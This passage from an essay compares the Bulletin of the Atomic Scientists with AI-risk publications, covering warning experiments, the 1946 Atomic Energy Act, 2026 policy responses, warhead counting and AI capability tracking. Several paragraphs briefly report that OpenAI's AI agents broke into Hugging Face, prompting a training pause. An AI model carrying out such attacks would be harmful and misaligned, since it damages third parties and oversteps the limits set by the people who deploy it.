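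Rethink Priorities' samples were larger. If the April poll was about the same size as the June one, the threshold for answers near 25% is about 2.4 points. The three-point changes barely exceed it, and adjusting a sample to match the population usually increases the true error. The researchers sensibly concluded that any increase in worry was small and might be negligible. Even a clear increase could have come from other news about AI that spring.

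The same difficulty affects longer comparisons. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (April 2026) cited Pew Research Center's finding that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew's earlier surveys had put the figure at 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. That 14-point rise is far too large to be sampling error, but the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in the same months that tens of millions of people first used ChatGPT. The figure then stayed about the same through three years of further warnings.

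In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei instead attributes the public's bad opinion of AI to decades of distrust in companies, governments and the technology industry, and denies that he and other AI leaders are mainly responsible. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but polls of general concern can't refute it, because someone who fears losing a job to a company they distrust may well give Pew the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

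### What the experiments found

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from that of other news by randomly assigning who reads it. Critics often say that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They recruited Americans for all three experiments and Britons for one, and recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

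Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about present harms such as bias and false information, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of writing similar across topics.

The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, as the critics would expect. But this difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes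 and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it disappeared when they repeated the measurement with a larger sample.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about bias. But the participants answered right after reading a handful of headlines, and nobody checked their views a month later. The critics also fear that talk of extinction diverts regulators, funders and academics, as Bristow and colleagues explain. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also distinguishes the effect on readers from the effect on institutions, and concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves the question about institutions open. Settling it would require figures on grants, hearings and staff, because a minister who cares about both dangers may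 still have the money for only one new office.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether it matters who gives the warning. They showed 2,142 Americans a favourable text about AI's effect on the environment, an unfavourable one, or no text. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the unfavourable text lowered people's view of that effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The favourable text raised it by about 20 points in both cases. The source mattered for only one of the many outcomes measured, interest in buying a refrigerator with AI.

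The result suggests that a good journalist's report of what scientists have found can persuade people about as well as an article by the scientists. It doesn't show that the byline is unimportant, because both versions relied on the scientists' authority. The electricity that data centres use is also easier to measure than the chance of extinction, where a reader has to rely much more on the author's judgement. Nobody in the experiment worked for an AI company or had just resigned from one.

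Live events may have larger effects, although the evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% during the event. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the size of the change can't be generalised to the public. The difference between newcomers and experts is more believable, and it would be expected with any argument that experts have already heard.

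### Does repeated alarm wear people out?

If warnings wear out their audience, attention or concern should fall as the warnings accumulate. Polls show little sign of this. In various surveys, about 60% of people have said they are concerned about losing control of AI, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes that share as steady. It also reports that concern about AI's harms had declined in some polls, and it found no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing.

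They think the extinction warnings failed because most people never took much interest in them, not because people grew tired of them. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter, the 22-word statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

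The authors, most of whom work for groups that want stronger AI regulation, offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. The first explanation doesn't fit very well with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since their participants became somewhat more concerned about catastrophe after reading about it. But people can accept that a danger exists and still do nothing about it.

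Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would make people act. Respondents repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages, so it shows that people preferred the others to the ones about extinction, but not that the extinction messages had no effect. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and one good message about extinction might have raised the average for that theme. The respondents only chose between messages and did not have to sign or attend anything. Still, a campaign that wants ordinary voters to contact their representatives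 should take the result seriously. A magazine has a different job, and would serve its readers badly if it dropped a subject because they found it less compelling.

A footnote in the paper discusses why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion when warnings about AI have not. Its explanation is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of them remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The Bulletin could always point to something that had happened. AI publications can now point to the attack on Hugging Face, but a break-in at a software company is a much less powerful example than a ruined city.

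None of these studies tests fatigue directly, because no participant received the same kind of warning month after month. A publication could test it by randomly choosing some of its newsletter subscribers to receive a warning every month for a year and others to receive only one. It could then send everyone an article about the same new incident and compare what share of each group reads it. The Bulletin reports that each Clock announcement still brings in new newsletter subscribers, but counting new subscribers doesn't show how many people have stopped paying attention.

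Some people also object to the warnings because of their possible consequences. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, and the police found a manifesto that warned of human extinction. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that some of the public talk about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Fortune, 2026). One attack doesn't establish that warnings cause violence, and Altman, Lehane's own chief executive, signed the extinction statement. But the attack is a good reason for editors to avoid language that presents particular people as murderers. Companies may also fear regulation. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggests that the executives' talk of doom could backfire if voters respond by demanding it, though many of the people who signed the warnings would consider that a success.

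### How much the Bulletin did for the law of 1946

The atomic scientists' best claim to have changed a major decision rests on the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act put the American nuclear programme under five civilian commissioners, whereas the War Department's earlier bill would have allowed serving military officers to run it.

The scientists who went to Washington did a lot to stop the War Department's bill, but they also had allies in the government. Truman's budget officials disliked the bill because it limited the president's control over the new commission, and government lawyers drafted much of the alternative, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced on 20 December 1945.

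The Bulletin can't take much credit for the first part of this campaign. The War Department's bill reached Congress on 3 October, and its opponents had already slowed it by the time the first issue came out on 10 December. The magazine may have been more useful during the following months of debate, when scientists at different laboratories needed the same news and arguments to pass on to newspapers and politicians. Nobody can measure that contribution separately, because many of the same people wrote, lobbied and gave speeches. The scientists' movement deserves considerable credit for civilian control of nuclear energy, and the magazine probably deserves a small part of that credit.

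Their success was also incomplete. Months of patient explanation won them a civilian commission, but a scandal over a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which became public in February 1946, helped their opponents take back part of what they had gained. Congress then gave the armed forces a formal committee to deal with the commission, and the final law contained the kind of severe secrecy rules that the younger scientists had feared, with the death penalty for the worst offences.

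The people who warned about AI in 2026 had a harder task than the atomic scientists in one respect, because Pacing the Frontier's signatories asked the US government to support tools that nobody had yet specified. The atomic scientists were opposing a particular bill, so a member of Congress who agreed with them knew how to vote.

### Warnings and incidents in 2026

Governments have sometimes responded to warnings about AI without a major incident. In the autumn after the 2023 letters, Britain held the Bletchley Park summit and set up an AI safety institute, and President Biden signed an executive order requiring the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A warning's effect may depend less on its wording than on who is in power.

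The warnings of September 2026 reached President Trump within a day, and he responded by publicly refusing more regulation. The day after Amodei published his essay on slowing down, a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry needed more regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins AI wins". On the Monday he wrote that AI needed no control except a strong, smart president, and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against it. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. These remarks are quoted in an opinion column in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. The column is fiercely critical of Trump, but it takes the remarks from news agency reports.

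Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. These measures are closer to the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed than to the tools for slowing research that the employees had requested in July. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

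The warnings did not necessarily prompt everything that followed them, because any official who acted in September had also read about the attack on Hugging Face. The table lists what most probably prompted each decision, based on its timing and subject.

| When (2026) | Decision | Most likely prompt | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | The company's own choice |
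| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | A formal inquiry |
| 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise to admit outside evaluators | Amodei's essay | Public promises |
| 25 September | The US announces an AI incident channel with China | Unclear; it followed a summit | A diplomatic agreement |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord | Probably both | Voluntary |
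| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companies | Unclear | A formal inquiry |

The last case shows why timing alone is weak evidence of an effect. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it became public after a summer of break-ins and warnings, which makes it look like a response to them.

The incidents seem to have led to the most drastic decisions. OpenAI stopped some of its own work because of what its agents had done. Three years of letters asking companies to stop had not achieved this. The warnings probably mattered more to the choice of remedy. People who had never heard of outside evaluators would not think of them after an attack on a company's servers, and Amodei's essay supplied the idea. An essay published a year earlier might have persuaded nobody, and an incident might have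 led only to a few weeks of tighter security if no proposals had been available.

California and New York enacted their laws on frontier AI before the summer of 2026, so neither law can be a response to that summer's events. California passed its law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, although it does not take effect until January 2027. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to register from November 2026.

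California's law is a better example of expert influence than any of the letters. After the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics to report on how the state should regulate frontier AI. They published their report in June 2025, and the senator who had written the failed bill revised his new one in response. Outsiders can compare the report's recommendations with the text of the law. Unlike most warnings, the report was requested by a governor and had a legislator ready to use it.

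On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks, with witnesses from AI companies and people who had recently left them. A hearing is closer than a petition to what the atomic scientists did in Washington, because council members can question witnesses about anything they don't understand. But a city council has little power over frontier AI companies, and it is too early to tell whether the hearing will have any effect.

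### How a publication could check its own effect

Editors who want to know whether they have influenced a decision should write down beforehand what they expect to happen. For an article on outside evaluators, they might name the committee that could require such evaluators and the date by which it will decide. Afterwards they can search the bills and hearing transcripts for the article's proposals, and ask a few of the officials' staff what they read. Staff may flatter a journalist who asks, so a document that cites the article is better evidence. The editors should also record the articles that led to nothing, because a list of successes alone would make almost any magazine look influential.

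A publication can measure an article's effect on opinion without commissioning a national poll. It could send the article to a randomly chosen half of its newsletter subscribers, ask all subscribers the same questions two weeks later, and then send the article to the other half. Subscribers are unusually interested in the subject, so the result wouldn't apply to the whole public, but it would be more informative than the page views and social media counts that most annual reports present.

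Readers' knowledge may be the best thing for a magazine like the Bulletin to measure, because the magazine's main purpose is to help people understand dangers. A publication on AI could ask its readers whether anyone had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and what the agents were looking for there. If long-standing subscribers did no better than people who had just signed up, the editors would know they needed to explain the attack differently, even if many people had opened the article about it.

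## Lasting for decades in a field that changes within months

Few AI publications are old enough to have both long-standing and new subscribers, so few of their editors can compare the two groups. The Bulletin has kept publishing after the deaths of its founders, the end of the Cold War and the end of its regular print edition. But AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons, so some of what helped the Bulletin last may be of little use to a publication about AI.

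### What kept the Bulletin going

The founders ran the magazine for more than three years before it had a permanent parent organization. In 1949 a new nonprofit, the Educational Foundation for Nuclear Science, took on that role and began raising money. A nonprofit can hold savings, accept multi-year grants, and appoint a new editor when the old one leaves. The foundation still owned the magazine when Rabinowitch died in 1973, and in 2003 the board renamed the foundation after the magazine.

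Benedict told Mecklin that Tom Rosenbaum, a board member who later became the University of Chicago's provost, helped to secure free offices for the Bulletin at the university "in perpetuity". The university's library also keeps the Bulletin's records, but the Bulletin has its own board and staff. By contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg worked, belonged to Oxford University's philosophy faculty. By the institute's own account, the faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. An AI publication should look for a university that will lend it offices without employing its editors.

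The Bulletin stopped printing regularly at the end of 2008. Some older readers warned Benedict that she would lose them, and she accepted that. To stay in libraries, the Bulletin partnered with an academic publisher, first Sage and later Taylor & Francis. Mecklin puts the website's audience at roughly 600,000 readers a month, 15 or 20 times what it was when he arrived in 2011, which implies 30,000 to 40,000 then. The Bulletin printed an issue again in December 2025, but only to mark its eightieth anniversary.

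The staff was tiny for part of this time. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the editor, Mindy Kay Bricker, had one or two part-time colleagues to help with a special issue. Benedict and the office coordinator wrote articles for it, and Benedict recruited nearly half of the board members to write too. A publication that can't afford many reporters benefits from a board of experts who can write.

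The Bulletin has also managed to replace its editors. Bricker recruited Mecklin, who later succeeded her (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin*). In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) said that he was stepping down after 12 years. The advertisement for his job on Mediabistro required at least seven years in journalism, but an interest in nuclear risk, climate change and AI was only "strongly preferred". Weinberger, who got the job, had been national security editor of the Wall Street Journal, according to Hachette Book Group's *Sharon Weinberger*. Far more people could meet those requirements than could have succeeded Rabinowitch if his replacement had to be another scientist from the bomb project. The Bulletin can hire specialists separately, and in August 2026 Mecklin invited applications for editorial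 fellowships in biosecurity and AI.

The old articles are easy to find. Google scanned the issues from 1945 to 1998, and anyone can read them for free. The Bulletin charges for the archive on its own website, where nonsubscribers see only a preview of Oppenheimer's 1953 article. It sometimes republishes old articles. In the summer of 2023 it ran one a week, including Rabinowitch's account of the MIT meeting.

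### A wider subject, and the objection to it

The founders began widening the magazine's scope almost immediately. With the seventh issue, in March 1946, they dropped "of Chicago" from its title because the contents and contributors had spread well beyond the city. In 1978 the magazine ran a cover story on whether people were warming the Earth. Wilson and Kaiser write that the range of subjects grew after the Cold War, and by 2005 it included human rights and regional conflicts. Benedict thought the magazine was "all over the map".

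Benedict dropped some subjects and promoted others because she wanted to return to dangers that scientists understood. In 2007 the Bulletin took climate change into account when it set the Clock. Some board members objected that this would dilute the mission, and they still argued this, though less often, when Mecklin joined four years later. Benedict replied that the founders had been interested in every technology that could do harm, so this broader interest was in the Bulletin's "DNA".

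The change is easier to justify on practical grounds than by the founders' interests. Nuclear weapons had been fading from politics since the Soviet Union broke up, and a magazine only about them would have had trouble attracting readers and donors. The change also prepared the Bulletin for AI, because Mecklin could add the subject to an existing section on disruptive technologies.

But the objectors were partly right, because AI was not the main theme of any issue of the magazine in 2025. The themes that year were nuclear materials, environmental tipping points, pandemics, geopolitical flashpoints, the Trump administration's effect on the world order, and the future of the Bulletin's four subjects. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) leads with climate science, a few months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The website covers AI more regularly, but someone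 who subscribes to the magazine mainly for AI will often be disappointed.

A publication about AI alone has less need to widen its subject, because AI already affects weapons, jobs, medicine and schools. Its editor will more likely have to leave subjects out, as Benedict did with human rights.

### The Nuclear Notebook

The Nuclear Notebook is the best argument for a long-lived publication. It began in May 1987 as one page of text and one of charts, and its 2026 article on Russia runs to 34 pages. Norris and Arkin, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, compiled it in its early years. Four researchers at the Federation of American Scientists compile it now, and their work has its own funders, including the Carnegie Corporation and Ploughshares. The column has therefore survived a complete change of authors and of the organisation behind it. According to the Federation's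 *FAS Nuclear Notebook*, it is the most visited section of the Bulletin's website.

Russia keeps the size of its arsenal secret, so Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) have to estimate it. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, they explain that they long relied on data from New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia told each other how many long-range warheads they had deployed. Russia last reported in September 2022, when it had 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 launchers. The researchers look for changes since then in satellite photographs of missile silos, air bases and submarine bases. They also read budgets, company reports and Russian generals' end-of-year interviews. They check each number against several sources and, where possible, privately with officials.

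They then correct for the treaty's odd counting rules. The treaty counted one warhead for every deployed bomber, although Russian bombers normally carry none, and ignored the weapons stored at their bases. The Notebook's authors count stored weapons that crews could load quickly. Their results for March 2026 were:

| Part of the Russian arsenal | Estimated warheads |
|---|---|
| On land-based long-range missiles | 892 |
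| On submarine missiles | 704 |
| At heavy bomber bases | 200 |
| Long-range warheads in storage | 810 |
| Shorter-range warheads | 1,794 |
| **Military stockpile** | **4,400** |
| Retired and awaiting dismantlement | 1,020 |
| **Total** | **5,420** |

The figures look more exact than they are. The estimate for shorter-range warheads is the weakest, because nearly all the launchers can also fire conventional weapons, so counting launchers would give too high a number. In March 2026 US Strategic Command published its own estimate of about 4,600 warheads, including up to 2,000 shorter-range ones. It was the first such American disclosure in more than thirty years. Kristensen and colleagues already agreed with the long-range figure but revised their shorter-range estimate to fit the new total, so the agreement between the two totals is not independent confirmation. They describe the revision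 openly and say they don't have high confidence in the shorter-range number.

A better test of their methods came in May 2010, when the Pentagon disclosed that it had held 5,113 warheads the previous September. Kristensen wrote in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the estimate he and his colleagues had made in February 2009 was off by only 87 warheads, an error of less than 2%. In *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*, Norris and Kristensen (2010) told the Bulletin's readers how close the estimate was. However, the United States was more open than other nuclear powers, so the result doesn't show that estimates for Israel or North Korea are equally accurate.

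People who disagree about nuclear weapons use the Notebook's count, which is further evidence that they trust it. The project that compiles the Notebook also recommends ways to reduce the number and role of nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Information Project*. Yet the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants a stronger American military, lists the Notebook among the sources for the warhead chart in its *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026).

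Readers can still mistake a single warhead count for two independent ones. Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026), an interview with Mecklin, gives a world total of 12,187 warheads while discussing a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), since updated, gives the same number. The match is unsurprising, because Kristensen's team contributes to the Stockholm institute's yearbook. The researchers warn of an echo chamber in which reports keep citing one another.

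A long series lets readers check old predictions. In 2020 US Strategic Command expected Russia's shorter-range arsenal to grow significantly, and the Notebook reports that this has not happened so far. In 2022 the Pentagon expected China to have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. The Notebook now estimates 620, and its readers in 2030 will be able to check whether the Pentagon was right.

Even warheads are becoming harder to count. Britain stopped publishing its operational numbers in 2021, Russia and the United States stopped publishing treaty data in 2023, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop disclosing its total. New START expired that February. The Bulletin's Nuclear Notebook expects confidence in its Russian estimates to fall until a new agreement provides data.

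### Counting AI

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, maintains the nearest equivalent to the Notebook. Its public database of AI models includes estimates of how much calculation it took to train them. When a company publishes enough information, the estimate is simple. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta said that the largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and that it had trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

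6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

This matches Meta's own figure. When a company withholds these numbers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, Epoch has to use other evidence, such as how many chips the company had and how long they ran. Like the Notebook, Epoch labels some estimates as much less certain than others.

Epoch also uses satellite photographs and building permits to follow the construction of data centres. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published that September, put xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. Tracking data centres this way is probably the closest anyone outside the companies comes to counting missile silos. Data centres are too large to hide and take months or years to build, so the count stays useful for longer than a test score. But it only measures how much computing power a company has, which doesn't establish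 what its models can do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then works out the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it reported "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

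METR learns little about a model that passes nearly all the tasks in its test. It can add longer tasks, but this makes testing more expensive as models improve, whereas better warheads are no more expensive to count. To find out that a task takes a skilled person a month, METR has to pay someone for a month, and it needs several people and many tasks for a reliable average.

Epoch had similar trouble with the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its mathematics test. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

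Linking tests together can extend a trend after individual tests become too easy. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests, and Epoch can place an old test and a new one on the same scale because some models have taken both. Economists do something similar when they replace the goods in a price index. The drawback is that a point on the index has no everyday meaning, while most people know roughly what a nuclear warhead is. But warhead counts have limits too. The Notebook says that comparing today's numbers with those of the 1950s is like comparing apples and oranges, because modern forces are vastly more capable.

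The AI Incident Database goes out of date more slowly because it records events, and an accident in 2018 still happened however good later models become. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to include it and group it with other reports of the same incident. But the number of entries doesn't measure how dangerous AI is. The recent rise in entries came while many more people were using AI and many more reporters were writing about it. The database also depends largely on news coverage, so it will miss accidents that companies keep secret.

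### What doubling every four months does to a magazine

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks that AI can do doubles roughly every four months. If so, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) in *t* months:

- Between two issues of a magazine that appears every two months, it grows about 1.4 times.
- Between two editions of a yearly report, it grows 8 times.
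- In three years, it grows 512 times.

By contrast, the US government counted 3,750 warheads in its stockpile in September 2020 and 3,748 in September 2023.

The pace of AI progress is uncertain. In METR's January figures, the length of tasks that models can complete has doubled every 89 days since 2024 but about every 196 days since 2019, so it could grow by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6 between issues. If it doubled every four months, models would take only about 13 months to catch up with a new set of tasks ten times longer than the best model can manage.

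The Notebook's schedule would be far too slow for covering AI companies. The Notebook normally covers one country or subject at a time, and the researchers still link to a detailed article on Israel from 2021. A tracker that described a frontier AI company once every five years would be nearly useless. An AI publication could instead keep its data online, update it whenever a company releases a model, and use its magazine to explain the changes.

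Although the length of tasks that models can work on doubles every four months, many of the magazine's articles can stay current for longer. A model that can work on tasks 1.4 times as long isn't necessarily 1.4 times as dangerous, and many articles don't depend on the latest score. For example, Goudarzi's 2023 description of language models is out of date, but her question about the developers' motives is still worth asking. An article about company incentives or legal liability may be useful for years.

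Editors should therefore date any claim about what AI can or can't do and name the model it refers to. A later reader who finds "AI cannot do this" can't tell whether the claim was wrong when it was written or the systems have improved since. Adding dated notes to old articles would also give the magazine's archive some of the value of the Notebook's.

### AI publications that stopped

*Distill* was an online journal of machine learning research, founded in 2017 and known for interactive diagrams that showed how methods worked. *Distill Hiatus* (July 2021) announced a one-year break that might become indefinite, and the journal never resumed regular publication. The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had also come to doubt that a journal was needed, since authors could publish the same kind of article on their own websites. Some of their roles also conflicted. For example,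 they wanted to help authors improve drafts that they then had to judge impartially.

*Distill* had a good reputation and support from several leading AI companies, but it had no paid editors. Since it closed, Chris Olah, one of its founders, and his colleagues at Anthropic have published similar articles on their own site. These articles are detailed and widely read but, like other company essays, have no independent editor.

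The *Alignment Newsletter* depended mainly on one person. Rohin Shah began writing weekly summaries of new AI safety research in 2018, as a doctoral student, and continued after he joined DeepMind. In July 2022 he apologised for a long gap, saying he had been very busy and was also a little tired of writing it. The newsletter stopped after one more issue that month. It had thousands of subscribers and some other contributors, but nobody took over as editor.

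Students and researchers at Stanford founded *The Gradient*, a magazine of essays, in 2017. It has slowed down without formally closing, and by 2025 months could pass between new essays. The reasons are less clear than at *Distill*, but its editors were also volunteers, and student editors eventually graduate and find jobs.

Lack of time appears to have been a greater problem for *Distill* and the *Alignment Newsletter* than lack of readers. A legal body like the one the Bulletin acquired in 1949 would not have saved them unless it had also paid an editor. Rabinowitch is a partial counterexample, since he edited the Bulletin while holding a professorship, but a new publication should not count on finding someone like him. It should pay at least one editor and have a second person who can produce an issue alone.

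### Whether an AI publication should last

Some publications don't need to last. A newsletter about a single bill can close once the legislature has voted, freeing its staff for more useful work. *Distill*'s editors may have been right to stop when they no longer believed in the form. They left the old articles online and explained their decision, which is much better than letting a publication decay until its website disappears.

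Records are different because their value grows with age. The AI Incident Database and Epoch's data on models will be more useful in ten years if somebody keeps them up to date, and a gap would be hard to fill later. Companies withdraw old models and remove documents, so a researcher in 2036 may be unable to repeat a test or find out what a company promised in 2026. Donors who want to support something permanent should probably start with these records. They could reasonably fund a magazine of opinion for three years and then decide whether to continue.

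Whether a general magazine about AI risk should plan to last for decades depends partly on how fast AI develops. If the people who expect extremely capable systems by 2028 are right, most of the important decisions may come in the next few years, and an editor who saves money for the 2040s is making a mistake. If they are wrong, a magazine that exhausts its staff by 2028 won't be publishing when the public needs it. The Bulletin's founders faced a similar uncertainty. They started the magazine as an emergency measure, but Rabinowitch also wrote that educating people about the scientific age would take "a long, sustained effort".

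An editor can prepare for both outcomes at little cost. A publication can spend most of its money now and still agree in its first year on who would keep its articles and data if it closed. A university library is a good choice if it receives copies regularly and has permission to make them public. The Bulletin had been publishing for more than sixty years before Google scanned its back issues, but an AI publication can deposit each issue on the day it comes out.
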